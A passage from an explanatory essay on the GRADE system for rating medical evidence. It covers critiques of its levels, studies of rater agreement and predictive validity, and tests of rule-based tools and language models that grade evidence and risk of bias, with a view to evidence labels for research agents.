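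| Other things equal | A trial gives stronger evidence than an observational study that is otherwise the same | Poor, because the two kinds of study usually differ in many other ways |
| Typical | A typical trial gives stronger evidence than a typical observational study | Best, although no GRADE paper states it |
| Ideal | The best feasible trial gives stronger evidence than the best feasible observational study | Doubtful, because a rating that started from the ideal could only go down |

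The typical reading answers much of Stegenga's case. It allows for very bad trials and excellent observational studies, such as those that first linked smoking to lung cancer. But it makes the starting level an empirical claim about typical studies, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. In *Going from evidence to recommendations*, Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018) cite one comparison in which observational studies produced larger effects than trials and two that found no appreciable difference. The claim should also matter less once reviewers have examined the particular studies they are grading. Jerkert agrees with Stegenga that the ranking helps little in combining evidence from different study designs.

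The GRADE Working Group has since loosened the rule, partly in response to complaints from global health researchers. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* describes these complaints. The researchers often study complex programmes that are impractical to randomise. They also objected that a survey taken at a single moment started at the same level as a controlled interrupted time series. The latter compares trends before and after a change with those in a control group, and is much better evidence of cause and effect.

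Under the newer approach, any body of evidence can start with a high rating if reviewers use a rigorous tool to assess its risk of bias. ROBINS-I, which has seven domains and 34 questions, was the only tool the group recognised for observational studies. According to *GRADE guidelines* (2019), using it may make trials and observational studies easier to compare by putting them on the same scale for risk of bias.

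In practice, the change may make little difference to the final rating. *Intake of dietary fats and fatty acids*, a review of diet and type 2 diabetes, started observational studies at high but then took off two levels for lack of randomisation, unless the design reduced confounding and selection bias. In 2025, Core GRADE went back to starting observational studies at low. Guyatt and colleagues report that review teams often use ROBINS-I incorrectly, and say that both routes should lead to the same final rating. If they do, the starting level mostly just changes when reviewers deduct the two levels. Starting at high at least makes reviewers check how serious confounding is in the particular studies, which is close to what Stegenga wanted.

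The working group's *GRADE Guidance 44*, published in February 2026 by Cuello-Garcia, Morgan and colleagues, also addresses how to combine trials with observational studies. It tells reviewers to rate the certainty of the evidence, check whether the two designs found similar effects, identify which domains weaken each, and then decide whether to use one or both. Observational studies can now complement trials or even replace them. Reviewers of the stroke drug could apply this procedure to the two observational studies, but it does not cover the laboratory work.

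### One level per defect

Mercuri and colleagues give the example of a trial in which a new anti-inflammatory drug relieves pain better than a placebo. The evidence starts with a high rating. If the blinding was inadequate, reviewers lower the rating to moderate. If the blinding was good but the manufacturer paid for the trial, reviewers may suspect reporting bias and lower the rating to moderate for that reason instead. When patients report their own pain, inadequate blinding may or may not matter far more than the funding. GRADE's developers give no reason for treating the two defects as equal.

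The same flaw can have unequal effects. GRADE's levels form an ordinal scale, which ranks them but doesn't measure the distance between them. Suppose that 95% of claims rated high later hold up, 85% of those rated moderate, 60% of those rated low and 30% of those rated very low (these figures are invented). A serious flaw that moved a body of trials from high to moderate would then lower that percentage by 10 points, but one that moved observational studies from low to very low would lower it by 30. A further flaw would not change the observational studies' rating, because the scale has no lower level.

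The rules also give the same low rating to a body of trials with very serious flaws and a body of well-conducted observational studies. Mercuri and colleagues don't see why randomisation should make up for flaws that would otherwise destroy trust in a result. Stegenga attributes the equal ratings to the system's structure. Moving ratings by one or two steps on a four-step scale allows only two possible weights for each property, while a numerical score allows whatever weight the evidence supports.

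Mercuri and colleagues make a similar complaint about the rules for raising a rating. They think the cut-offs for a large effect, risk ratios of 2 and 5, seem arbitrary, and many useful drugs have smaller effects. In one review of medicines for people with coronary heart disease, only 2 of 21 studies found a risk ratio below 0.5. They also argue that requiring a large effect assumes that unknown confounders exaggerate benefits, when these could just as well hide benefits.

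This last argument is weaker than the others. The rule assumes only that confounders are less likely to produce large effects than small ones, not that they all work in one direction. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed in 1959 that a hidden factor can fully explain a risk ratio of 5 only if it is at least five times as common in the exposed group as in the unexposed group and multiplies the risk at least fivefold. Such factors are rare and hard to overlook. This justifies asking for a large effect, but not choosing thresholds of 2 and 5 over, say, 3 and 6.

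The best reply to the complaint about equal steps is that reviewers don't apply them mechanically, since they can decide that a defect lowers the rating by two levels, one level or not at all. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of an unblinded trial that measures deaths. In heart failure, doctors who know which patients got the new drug might give the others more of the many other effective treatments, so reviewers would probably lower the rating. In multiple sclerosis, there are few strong alternatives and none has affected mortality, so reviewers probably wouldn't lower it. Core GRADE users are also most suspicious of sets of small, industry-funded studies, rather than of every trial with a commercial sponsor.

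That flexibility makes ratings more sensible, but the weights now depend on the reviewer's judgement, and another reviewer might choose different ones. Ratings also depend on how reviewers sort defects into domains. Guyatt and colleagues warn that some risk-of-bias tools include items that Core GRADE users count as indirectness or imprecision, so the same defect may lower the rating twice.

Another argument for equal weights comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who showed in 1979 that adding up relevant factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than experts do, and nearly as well as a fitted formula. If nobody knows how much each defect matters, counting them equally may be reasonable. But Dawes could compare his predictions with actual outcomes, and GRADE's equal steps would need the same kind of test.

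### From a level to a degree of confidence

In three papers, Mercuri and Gafni examined whether GRADE as a whole is justified. *The evolution of GRADE (part 1)* (2018) covered the first two versions and found neither a theoretical argument nor data to explain why they included some criteria and left out others. It also found too little instruction on how to apply and combine the criteria, which left much to the user's judgement. *The evolution of GRADE (part 2)* (2018) reached the same verdict on the third version. By then, GRADE's developers were presenting transparency as its main merit, but they offered no evidence that using GRADE makes judgements more transparent.

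The last paper, *The evolution of GRADE (part 3)*, covers the later changes. "Quality of evidence" became "certainty of evidence", the working group clarified what certainty meant, and panels got a new framework for moving from evidence to decisions. None of these changes supplied the missing justification. Mercuri and Gafni conclude that enthusiasm for GRADE should be tempered until its developers show, by argument or by data, that it leads to valid recommendations. Nine years earlier, Kavanagh (2009) had similarly complained in *The GRADE System for Rating Clinical Guidelines* that no evidence showed GRADE itself to be reliable.

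The individual domains are easier to defend than the system as a whole. The unpublished antidepressant trials, for example, show why reviewers should look for publication bias. But we lack a reason to think that these particular domains, combined in this way, produce a level that deserves a specific amount of confidence. Even for risk of bias alone, Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know how often it leads to actual bias.

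GRADE's developers meant it to make reviewers' judgements visible, not to replace them. They wrote in 2004 that it "does not remove the need for judgment", and in 2011 that nobody should think it allows reviewers to determine quality objectively. A reader of the heart failure review can see that the rating dropped because the confidence interval crossed a threshold of 10 admissions per 1000. Someone who thinks 5 admissions matter can reject that step and keep the rest. This is an advantage over a panel that only announces its conclusion, whether or not the four levels predict anything.

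Mercuri and colleagues are not satisfied with this reply. If judgement ultimately decides the rating, they see little difference between GRADE and the expert consensus meetings it was supposed to improve on. Panels at those meetings could also write down their reasons. They repeat the philosopher Miriam Solomon's observation that experts settled GRADE's own hierarchy of evidence by consensus. They also suspect the criteria are redundant, because anyone skilled enough to judge whether a limitation is "serious" could assess the studies without them.

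The charge that GRADE's rules are redundant goes too far. Skilled people forget things, and a fixed list makes it harder to overlook indirectness or to excuse a weak study whose result one likes. But the argument that GRADE makes judgements open supports the written reasons more than the label. Someone who reads only the word "moderate" doesn't see those reasons and has to trust that the word corresponds to some degree of confidence, which Mercuri and Gafni say nobody has shown.

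### Objections that reach beyond GRADE

Some of these objections concern rules that a scheme for research agents could leave out. Grading a claim about a company's revenue or a change in the law doesn't require a starting level for randomised trials or a cut-off for large risk ratios. The scheme could also have a level higher than a single good study can reach.

Stegenga's objection that real studies differ from ideal types is harder to answer. If an agent starts every journal article at high and every company web page at low, it will overrate bad articles and underrate a company's page listing its own prices. A starting level based on source type is defensible only in Jerkert's typical sense, as a first guess that the agent revises after reading the source.

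The prayer trial is a problem for any scheme that rates evidence by its features and ignores the claim's content. An agent could truthfully report that a randomised trial in a leading medical journal supports retroactive prayer, and a reader who took the rating as the probability that the claim is true would be badly misled. Designers therefore have to decide whether a rating describes the evidence or the chance that the claim is true, and tell readers which. If it describes only the evidence, the agent can flag an implausible claim separately.

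The objection about equal steps applies whenever a scheme combines different kinds of defect into a single level. Someone has to decide, for example, how old a source must be to count as badly as a given amount of bias. Rating coverage, freshness and reliability separately leaves that decision to the reader.

Every scheme also has to show that its levels deserve the confidence readers place in them, which is harder for research agents than for guideline panels. A panel publishes its reasons for a limited number of ratings, and critics can spend years disputing them. An agent may produce more than a hundred labels in a few minutes for one reader who checks none of them. Showing its reasoning does little to protect that reader, so the labels need a record of accuracy.

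## Do trained raters agree, and do their grades predict anything?

Some researchers have tested GRADE by having several people grade the same evidence independently to see whether they chose the same level (inter-rater reliability). Others have checked whether the levels predict which findings hold up in new studies (predictive validity).

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer, but some of that agreement is luck. If two raters each call 90% of the evidence "low" at random, they will still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

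κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if the raters used each category as often as they did but chose independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two raters sort 100 bodies of evidence into "higher" (high or moderate) and "lower" (low or very low). The table shows two invented results.

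| | Mixed evidence | Mostly weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "higher" | 40 | 2 |
| Both say "lower" | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first rater says "higher" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says "higher" | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

With mixed evidence, each rater says "higher" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. With mostly weak evidence, each rater says "higher" 12 times in 100, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.79. The same observed agreement of 0.80 is then barely above chance, and kappa is close to zero.

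The second kappa is low, even though the raters disagree about 20 bodies of evidence in both cases, because they rarely agree on which ones are better than the rest. At least one rater picked out 22 as better, but both raters picked only 2 of those. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%) but had a kappa of only 0.18, because 52 of those 53 were "yes". Rebalancing the agreed cases to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77.

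Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between high and very low the same as one between high and moderate. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With the common squared weights, a one-level disagreement on a four-level scale gets 0.89 of full credit and a two-level disagreement gets 0.56. The intraclass correlation treats the levels as numbers and estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the bodies of evidence rather than from the raters. It also falls when the bodies of evidence are all similar in strength.

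### Trained raters and ordinary reviewers

Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested GRADE under favourable conditions in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. The 25 raters were 15 members of the GRADE Working Group and 10 students of health research methods. After two training exercises, they independently rated the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. Inter-rater reliability for two raters rose from 0.27 by impression to 0.72 with GRADE in the working group, and from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students.

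The experts' impressions were no more alike than the students', so expertise alone did not produce agreement. Going through GRADE's domains probably did, but a second look at the evidence without GRADE might also have helped, and the study did not test this. Several of GRADE's developers, including Guyatt and Schünemann, co-wrote the study.

Reliability rose further with more raters, to 0.74–0.80 for three and 0.79–0.84 for four. Having pairs of raters agree on a consensus rating did not improve it. The way reliability rises suggests what the figures measure. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

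r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.49, the formula gives reliabilities of 0.66, 0.74 and 0.79 for two, three and four raters. If r is 0.56, it gives 0.72, 0.79 and 0.84. These match the published figures almost exactly, so the reliability of about 0.7 appears to be for the average of two people's grades. One trained person alone would have a reliability of about 0.5 using GRADE and below 0.2 grading by impression.

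*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) tested GRADE in more ordinary conditions. Four experienced reviewers, who had read the guidance but had no formal GRADE training, graded the evidence in three of their own centre's reviews. Two people graded each review. The table shows kappa, or the percentage of agreement where the researchers could not calculate kappa.

| | Bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff tears | Pain after hip fracture |
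|---|---|---|---|
| Number of assessments | 51 | 24 | 36 |
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

The percentages appear where at least one rater gave the same answer every time. Observed agreement then equals chance agreement, and the formula gives either zero or zero divided by zero.

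Surprisingly, precision, the domain that depends most on numbers, had the lowest kappa in two of the three reviews. The raters often had no agreed threshold for an important effect, and raters with different thresholds can rate the same interval differently, as in the heart failure example. Some comparisons also had no pooled estimate and therefore no confidence interval to judge. The raters also had no rule for converting a nine-point quality score for cohort studies into three categories of bias. Some gave "low" to any evidence at all and kept "very low" for cases with none.

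Raters agreed more about consistency, partly because they relied on the I² statistic. They generally called results consistent if I² was below 20% and inconsistent if it was above 50%. Cut-offs like these help raters agree, but they would have been misleading in the knee replacement review, where I² was high even though nearly all the trials favoured the treatment.

Training explains part of the gap between the two studies. The material also differed, since Mustafa and colleagues used quantitative syntheses, while Hartling and colleagues graded every important outcome in their reviews, whether or not the results could be pooled. Differences in the statistics explain much of the rest. Hartling and colleagues' kappa describes single raters and counts near misses as full disagreements, while the headline figure from Mustafa and colleagues seems to describe an average of two raters. Compared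 with a single-rater reliability of about 0.5, the kappa of 0.44 for bronchiolitis looks ordinary, but the 0.18 for hip fracture still looks poor.

Other studies also give mixed results. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues found that agreement between raters varied with the complexity of the evidence (*Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*). Wu, Chung and colleagues trained raters to apply GRADE to 100 of Cochrane's systematic reviews of health care (*CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*). The intraclass correlation was 0.38 for individuals and 0.52 for pairs who had reached a consensus.

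In *Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development, and Evaluation and Confidence in Network Meta-Analysis* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025), 13 assessors graded network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. Agreement ranged from 0.49 to 0.70 on Gwet's AC, which is less sensitive than kappa to a lopsided mix of grades. The median time per network ranged from 160 to 481 minutes.

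### Splitting the judgement into smaller questions

Narrower questions might help if raters disagree about broad judgements such as "serious risk of bias". *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments* (Meader, King and colleagues, 2014) breaks the five domains into questions such as whether the trials concealed allocation and whether the outcome was a surrogate. Seven reviewers, six of whom had no formal training or experience with GRADE, tried the checklist on 29 meta-analyses of randomised trials, with two reviewers for each. An assessment took a median of 30 minutes.

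Agreement was substantial or better (a weighted kappa above 0.60) on 70% of the questions. Raters agreed perfectly on factual questions, such as the size of I² or whether the trials ended as scheduled. But agreement was worse than chance on whether the patients and treatments in the trials matched the review's question. The checklist concentrated disagreement in a few questions that needed judgement, which at least shows where a second opinion would be useful.

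Reviewers using the checklist still had to decide how far to lower a rating. The same group therefore built SAQAT, the Semi-Automated Quality Assessment Tool, which Stewart, Higgins and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*. It feeds the checklist answers into a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables in which the value of one changes the probabilities of others. The network calculates how likely a serious problem is in each domain and combines these results into a probability for each of the four levels, such as 60% moderate, 30% low and 10% for the other two combined. Reviewers can use the most likely level as the grade or report all four probabilities.

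In the second paper on the tool, Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015) first compared two people who used it independently. The two raters' overall ratings agreed well (weighted kappa 0.79). So did their ratings of indirectness (0.69), even though they disagreed about whether the patients and treatments matched the question. The network gave most weight to surrogate outcomes, which were easy to spot, so disagreement on the harder questions had little effect on the result.

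The second comparison was less encouraging. A reviewer with no GRADE experience used SAQAT on 15 Cochrane reviews in mental health, and a long-standing member of the GRADE Working Group graded the same reviews in the usual way. They disagreed on 12 of the 15, and the weighted kappa was 0.11. SAQAT marked reviews down particularly heavily for inconsistency, so the researchers changed its weights and also made it penalise unclear reporting. These changes reduced the disagreements to 7 and raised kappa to 0.35. However, the researchers tested the new version on the same 15 reviews, and the confidence interval in their results table runs from −0.09 to 0.87.

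One remaining difference is a matter of principle, because the expert ignored problems too small to lower the rating in any one domain, while the network added them up. Core GRADE's advice allows several nearly serious problems to count together, so the network's approach may be correct. Agreement with an expert can't show which approach is better, so settling the question requires evidence about which grades prove accurate.

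### Testing grades against later studies

*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) describes such a test. Researchers can rarely observe a treatment's true effect, so the test uses the stability of the estimate instead. If an estimate is close to the truth, later studies shouldn't change it much.

They needed to know what readers expect from each level. Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015) had earlier surveyed 244 people who write or use systematic reviews, asking for the minimum chance, at each level, that an effect would stay substantially the same (*Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*). The average answers were 86% for high, 61% for moderate and 34% for low. The survey fixed the minimum for very low at 0%.

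Gartlehner and colleagues took 50 bodies of evidence from 37 Cochrane reviews. Each contained more than eight randomised trials and had a grade of high in its review. The team pooled only the earliest trials from each, such as the first four or the first six. This produced 160 partial bodies of evidence, with the final estimate as the standard for each. Thirteen professional reviewers graded the partial bodies without knowing how the evidence had turned out. Two reviewers graded each one independently, with an intraclass correlation of 0.56, and then resolved any differences.

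An early estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed. The researchers used three definitions of "similar". Only 71–76% of estimates graded high were stable, against an expected minimum of 86%. Estimates graded moderate were stable about as often as expected, and those graded low or very low were stable more often than expected. On the strictest definition, 54% of estimates graded very low were stable, while readers expected at most 33%.

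The concordance index, or C index, measures how well the grades separate stable estimates from unstable ones. Take every possible pair of one stable and one unstable estimate. The index is the share of pairs in which the stable estimate had the higher grade, with ties counting half:

C = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

GRADE scored between 0.56 and 0.58 across the three definitions, on a scale where a coin toss would score 0.50 and a perfect forecast 1. The confidence intervals extended down to 0.50 or slightly below. Given one finding that will last and one that won't, the grades would therefore do little better than a coin toss at identifying the one that will last.

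A C index of 1 was never realistic, though, because nearly three quarters of the estimates were graded moderate or low, so many pairs tied. If stability at each level had been in the middle of the range that readers expected (93%, 73%, 47% and 17%), the same mix of grades would have given a C index of about 0.75. GRADE's actual score was little more than a quarter of the way from 0.50 to 0.75.

Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that many low and very low grades were too strict, but two features of their design biased the study toward that conclusion. They included only evidence that eventually earned a high grade, so the later trials in their sample probably confirmed the early ones more often than usual. The final estimates also included the early trials, which pulled the early and final estimates closer together.

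The result for high grades rests on only 17 estimates. The 160 estimates overlapped, since they came from just 50 bodies of evidence. Six of the 13 graders had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer, and the graders followed a slightly adapted version from a US government programme. All the evidence came from randomised trials, so the study can't show whether GRADE correctly separates trials from observational studies. Stability is also an imperfect substitute for truth, because all the trials of a drug may share the same bias.

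A follow-up study, *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, examined why high grades fail. Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues randomly selected 100 Cochrane reviews with an outcome rated high and tested whether each had enough data to rule out a chance result. 38 of the 100 did not. When two investigators regraded those 38 outcomes, they found that 74% should not have been rated high under the existing guidance. About 28 of the 100 high ratings were therefore mistakes in applying GRADE, which better training or checking might have prevented.

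### Evidence from updated reviews

Later studies avoid including only evidence that ended up strong. Cochrane updates its reviews, so researchers can compare the original grade with any later change in the estimate.

In *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence*, Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) compared the grades in 207 pairs of original and updated reviews. They report that low and very low grades had 2.1 times higher odds of changing category than higher grades, mostly because upgrades outnumbered downgrades (33 to 16 among the reviews with usable effect sizes). These odds describe changes in the grade, not in the finding. On average, effect sizes barely shifted, whether the grade went up or down. The researchers considered this a serious problem for current methods of appraising evidence, although the estimates were imprecise, especially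 for downgrades.

*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) provides a more direct test, using 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials that were updated with new data between 2016 and 2021. An estimate counted as unchanged if it kept its direction and its level of statistical significance. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones, but the two studies define stability differently.

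| Original grade | Stability readers expected | Observed by Gartlehner and colleagues | Unchanged in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | At least 86% | 71–76% | 93% (27 of 29) |
| Moderate | 61–85% | Within the expected range | 76% (34 of 45) |
| Low | 34–60% | More than expected | 65% (31 of 48) |
| Very low | At most 33% | 54% on the strictest definition | 75% (21 of 28) |

High grades do much better here, but the test was easier because an estimate could count as unchanged even if its size changed. Some updates may also have added too little evidence to change anything. In the 2022 study, which drew on Cochrane reviews from the same years, 71 updates added only one trial. The 93% figure is based on 29 reviews and has a confidence interval of roughly 78% to 98%.

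Stability differed little among the three grades below high, and very low evidence was about as stable as moderate evidence. The counts in the table give a C index of about 0.60, close to the 2015 result. So GRADE may distinguish high-certainty evidence from the rest, but neither study shows that its three lower grades predict different amounts of stability. This also matters when deciding how many levels a label should have.

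The pattern was clearer for the number of domains with limitations. Estimates were unchanged in 93% of reviews with no limitations, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The group with three is probably small, so the pattern may be partly chance. It still gives some support to counting defects, which Mercuri and colleagues criticised as lacking justification.

### Agreement without validity

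Low agreement among graders limits how well their grades can predict anything else. In classical test theory, a rating's correlation with another measure can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. With a reliability of 0.56, as in the 2015 study before the graders resolved their differences, the maximum correlation is about 0.75.

Agreement between raters doesn't make their grades predictive. Two raters who graded every study by the first letter of its title would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but their grades would predict nothing. Wu, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned raters to use either GRADE or CHIMERAS, a system they had developed themselves, on the same 100 reviews. CHIMERAS users agreed more closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.54 for individuals and 0.78 for pairs, against 0.38 and 0.52 for GRADE. But GRADE users rated 77% of the reviews low or very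 low, compared with 10% for CHIMERAS users. The trial can't show which system was closer to the truth, because the researchers didn't follow up any of the findings.

Anyone designing an evidence label for research agents could easily repeat this mistake. A fixed rule, such as "two journal articles from the past three years count as strong", would give a claim the same label no matter who or what applied it. But to find out whether the label predicts anything, the designers would have to record each claim's label, wait for new evidence, and count how many claims at each level held up.

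## Can language models grade evidence?

Reviewers in the study by Meader and colleagues took a median of 30 minutes to assess one meta-analysis with a checklist. At that pace, a person would need about 70 hours to grade the 142 statements in an average GPT-5 deep research report. To label every claim, software has to do most of the grading. Researchers have tried three designs: a classifier trained on past grades, a program that applies explicit rules, and a language model that reads the evidence and assigns a grade itself.

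### Three designs

*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes EvidenceGRADEr, a classifier trained on 13,440 graded bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. Its inputs were numerical data (such as the number of participants and studies, and the confidence interval), categories such as the medical field, and text, including the review's abstract and conclusions. A neural network combined these inputs to predict the grade. Other versions predicted the reviewers' reasons for lowering the grade.

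The team measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. EvidenceGRADEr scored about 0.5 on GRADE's four levels, where random guessing scored 0.25, and 0.74 when the team merged the levels into two. It scored 0.78 for detecting risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision. However, reviewers had marked down most of the evidence for each of these problems, so always answering "yes" would have scored 0.74 and 0.71. EvidenceGRADEr scored between 0.3 and 0.4 for the three rarer problems.

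A classifier like EvidenceGRADEr learns what reviewers usually do, including mistakes such as the unwarranted high ratings that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found. EvidenceGRADEr also relied heavily on the reviews' abstracts and conclusions, which reviewers write after appraising the evidence, so a research agent that starts from separate papers doesn't have them.

Explicit rules need no training examples. A programmer might write "if I² is above 50%, lower the rating by one level", and anyone can read the rule and object to it. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, an open-source tool that uses such rules to apply an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its ratings matched the human reviewers' 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Hartling and colleagues found the same kappa between two people grading the bronchiolitis evidence.

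URSE was most accurate on things a program can look up, with an accuracy of 0.97 for imprecision and 0.90 for I², compared with 0.73 for risk of bias. The imprecision figure is less impressive than it seems, because the tool judges imprecision by the number of participants. A rule that only counts participants would probably miss the imprecision in the invented heart failure review, which lost a level for it despite having 7,000 participants.

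The GRADE Working Group is building an official tool, GRADErater, which also uses decision rules. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the project group wrote rules for every domain from official guidance and had GRADE experts validate them. A first version is online, and the developers are evaluating its rules and interface. They will then revise it and ask the working group for formal approval. They want people to oversee the ratings and plan to add generative AI features later.

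Rules still need inputs, some of which are judgements. *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence* used rules to rate study limitations, indirectness and inconsistency in two network meta-analyses. But the inputs included risk-of-bias and indirectness ratings for each study, and two reviewers had to agree on the indirectness ratings first.

Gordon Guyatt's group is developing another tool, for Core GRADE. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, lists what a human reviewer must still specify or check:

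- the question, including the population, intervention, comparison and outcome
- the source of the baseline risks
- the threshold for rating certainty
- the minimal important difference (MID) for every outcome, if that is the threshold
- whether the estimate is so close to the null that the claim should become "little or no effect", if the null is the threshold
- the statistical model for pooling the studies (fixed or random effects)
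- how far high-risk studies must dominate the evidence before the rating drops for risk of bias
- any subgroup analyses, including which group should show the larger effect

Guyatt adds that this list is incomplete, and that the software should justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them. These decisions can determine the rating, as the choice of MID did in the heart failure example. A guideline panel can make them in advance, but someone who types a quick question into a research agent won't, so the agent has to choose a threshold itself and should show the reader which one it used.

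Prompting a language model takes the least preparation. The user supplies a study and some instructions, and the model returns a rating with reasons. It can interpret a methods section that no simple rule could handle. But nobody can inspect how it weighed the study's defects, and it may give a different answer if asked to rate the same study again.

### Rating the risk of bias in a trial

Several studies have tested prompted models on judging the risk of bias in a single study, a narrower task than a full GRADE rating. Cochrane has two tools for doing this with randomised trials. With RoB 1, from 2011, reviewers rate seven domains, such as allocation concealment and blinding, as low, unclear or high risk. RoB 2, from 2019, has five domains and the ratings low, some concerns and high. Reviewers using RoB 2 answer a series of questions to reach each rating.

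In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the methods sections of 75 trials from Cochrane reviews. They prompted it to rate each RoB 1 domain and gave it a rule for combining the ratings into an overall one. GPT-4o matched the reviewers' overall rating for 38 trials, or 51%, compared with 37% expected by chance. The reviewers had rated 53 of the trials as high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have matched them 71% of the time, with a kappa of zero. GPT-4o rated 12 of those 53 trials as low risk. Some of these misses may have occurred because GPT-4o saw only the methods sections, while the reviewers could also consult the rest of the article and the trial's protocol.

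Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, gave four models the full articles, and protocols where available, for 100 trials from Cochrane reviews (for RoB 1) and 100 from meta-analyses in leading medical journals (for RoB 2). Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, tested o3 on one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses. They compared its ratings with the original reviewers' ratings and with those of a new panel that had not seen the originals.

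The table shows kappa for the overall ratings, except for the RoB 1 figures from Nyrhi and colleagues, which cover the ratings in all seven domains. Only Gandhi and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses.

| Study | Tool and sample | Model | Kappa with human reviewers | Kappa between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | RoB 1, 75 trials | GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 1, 100 trials | DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
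| | | o3 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| | | Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| | | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | RoB 2, 100 trials | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| | | DeepSeek v3 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| | | Grok 3 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| | | o3 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | RoB 2, 50 trials | o3 | 0.23 (new panel), 0.14 (original reviewers) | Not reported |

The four models in the study by Nyrhi and colleagues did little better than chance on RoB 2, and all four confidence intervals include zero. The tests in all three studies ran between February and May 2025, so the figures are for models now well behind the best available.

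People also disagree a lot on RoB 2. Nyrhi and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained reviewers typically reached a kappa of only 0.15–0.20. Gandhi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.36 between the new panel and the original reviewers, and 0.56 among members of the panel. So o3 agreed with each group less than the two groups agreed with each other, although the margins of error are wide with a sample of 50 trials. Inconsistent reviewers also limit how well any model can score. If a reviewer's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect grader's correlation with them could not exceed about 0.45.

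The models were often stricter than the reviewers. o3 rated 34% of the 50 trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the new panel and 12% for the original reviewers. o3 rated seven trials high risk that the original reviewers had rated low risk, and the new panel did the same for three. Neither rated any trial low risk that the original reviewers had rated high risk. The new panel was also stricter than the original reviewers, so some of o3's strictness may have been justified.

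Nyrhi and colleagues concluded that the models mostly applied the tool too strictly. The models also failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even when they had correctly identified the registration numbers, and then marked trials down for selective reporting. Replacing those ratings with the reviewers' own did little to improve overall agreement.

Models can do much better on simple questions. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality*, Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-3.5, an old and fairly weak model, on 300 systematic reviews that people had assessed with 27 yes-or-no items. On 100 other reviews, its mean kappa with human reviewers was 0.90. The extra training and the simple questions probably both helped. Meader and colleagues found that people also agreed best on factual items.

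### Grading a claim without reading its evidence

An agent could also ask a model how strong the evidence for a claim is, without reading the studies. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested this on 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including general, medical and reasoning models. He collected 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources. Four of the sources supplied grades for a total of 20,611 claims, and he converted these grades to a four-level scale.

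| Source of graded claims | Number | Origin of the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, an automatic database of trial reports | 19,870 | An automatic risk-of-bias score, cut into three bands: moderate, low and very low |
| A catalogue of medical reversals | 395 | The practice's apparent grade before a trial overturned it, almost always high |
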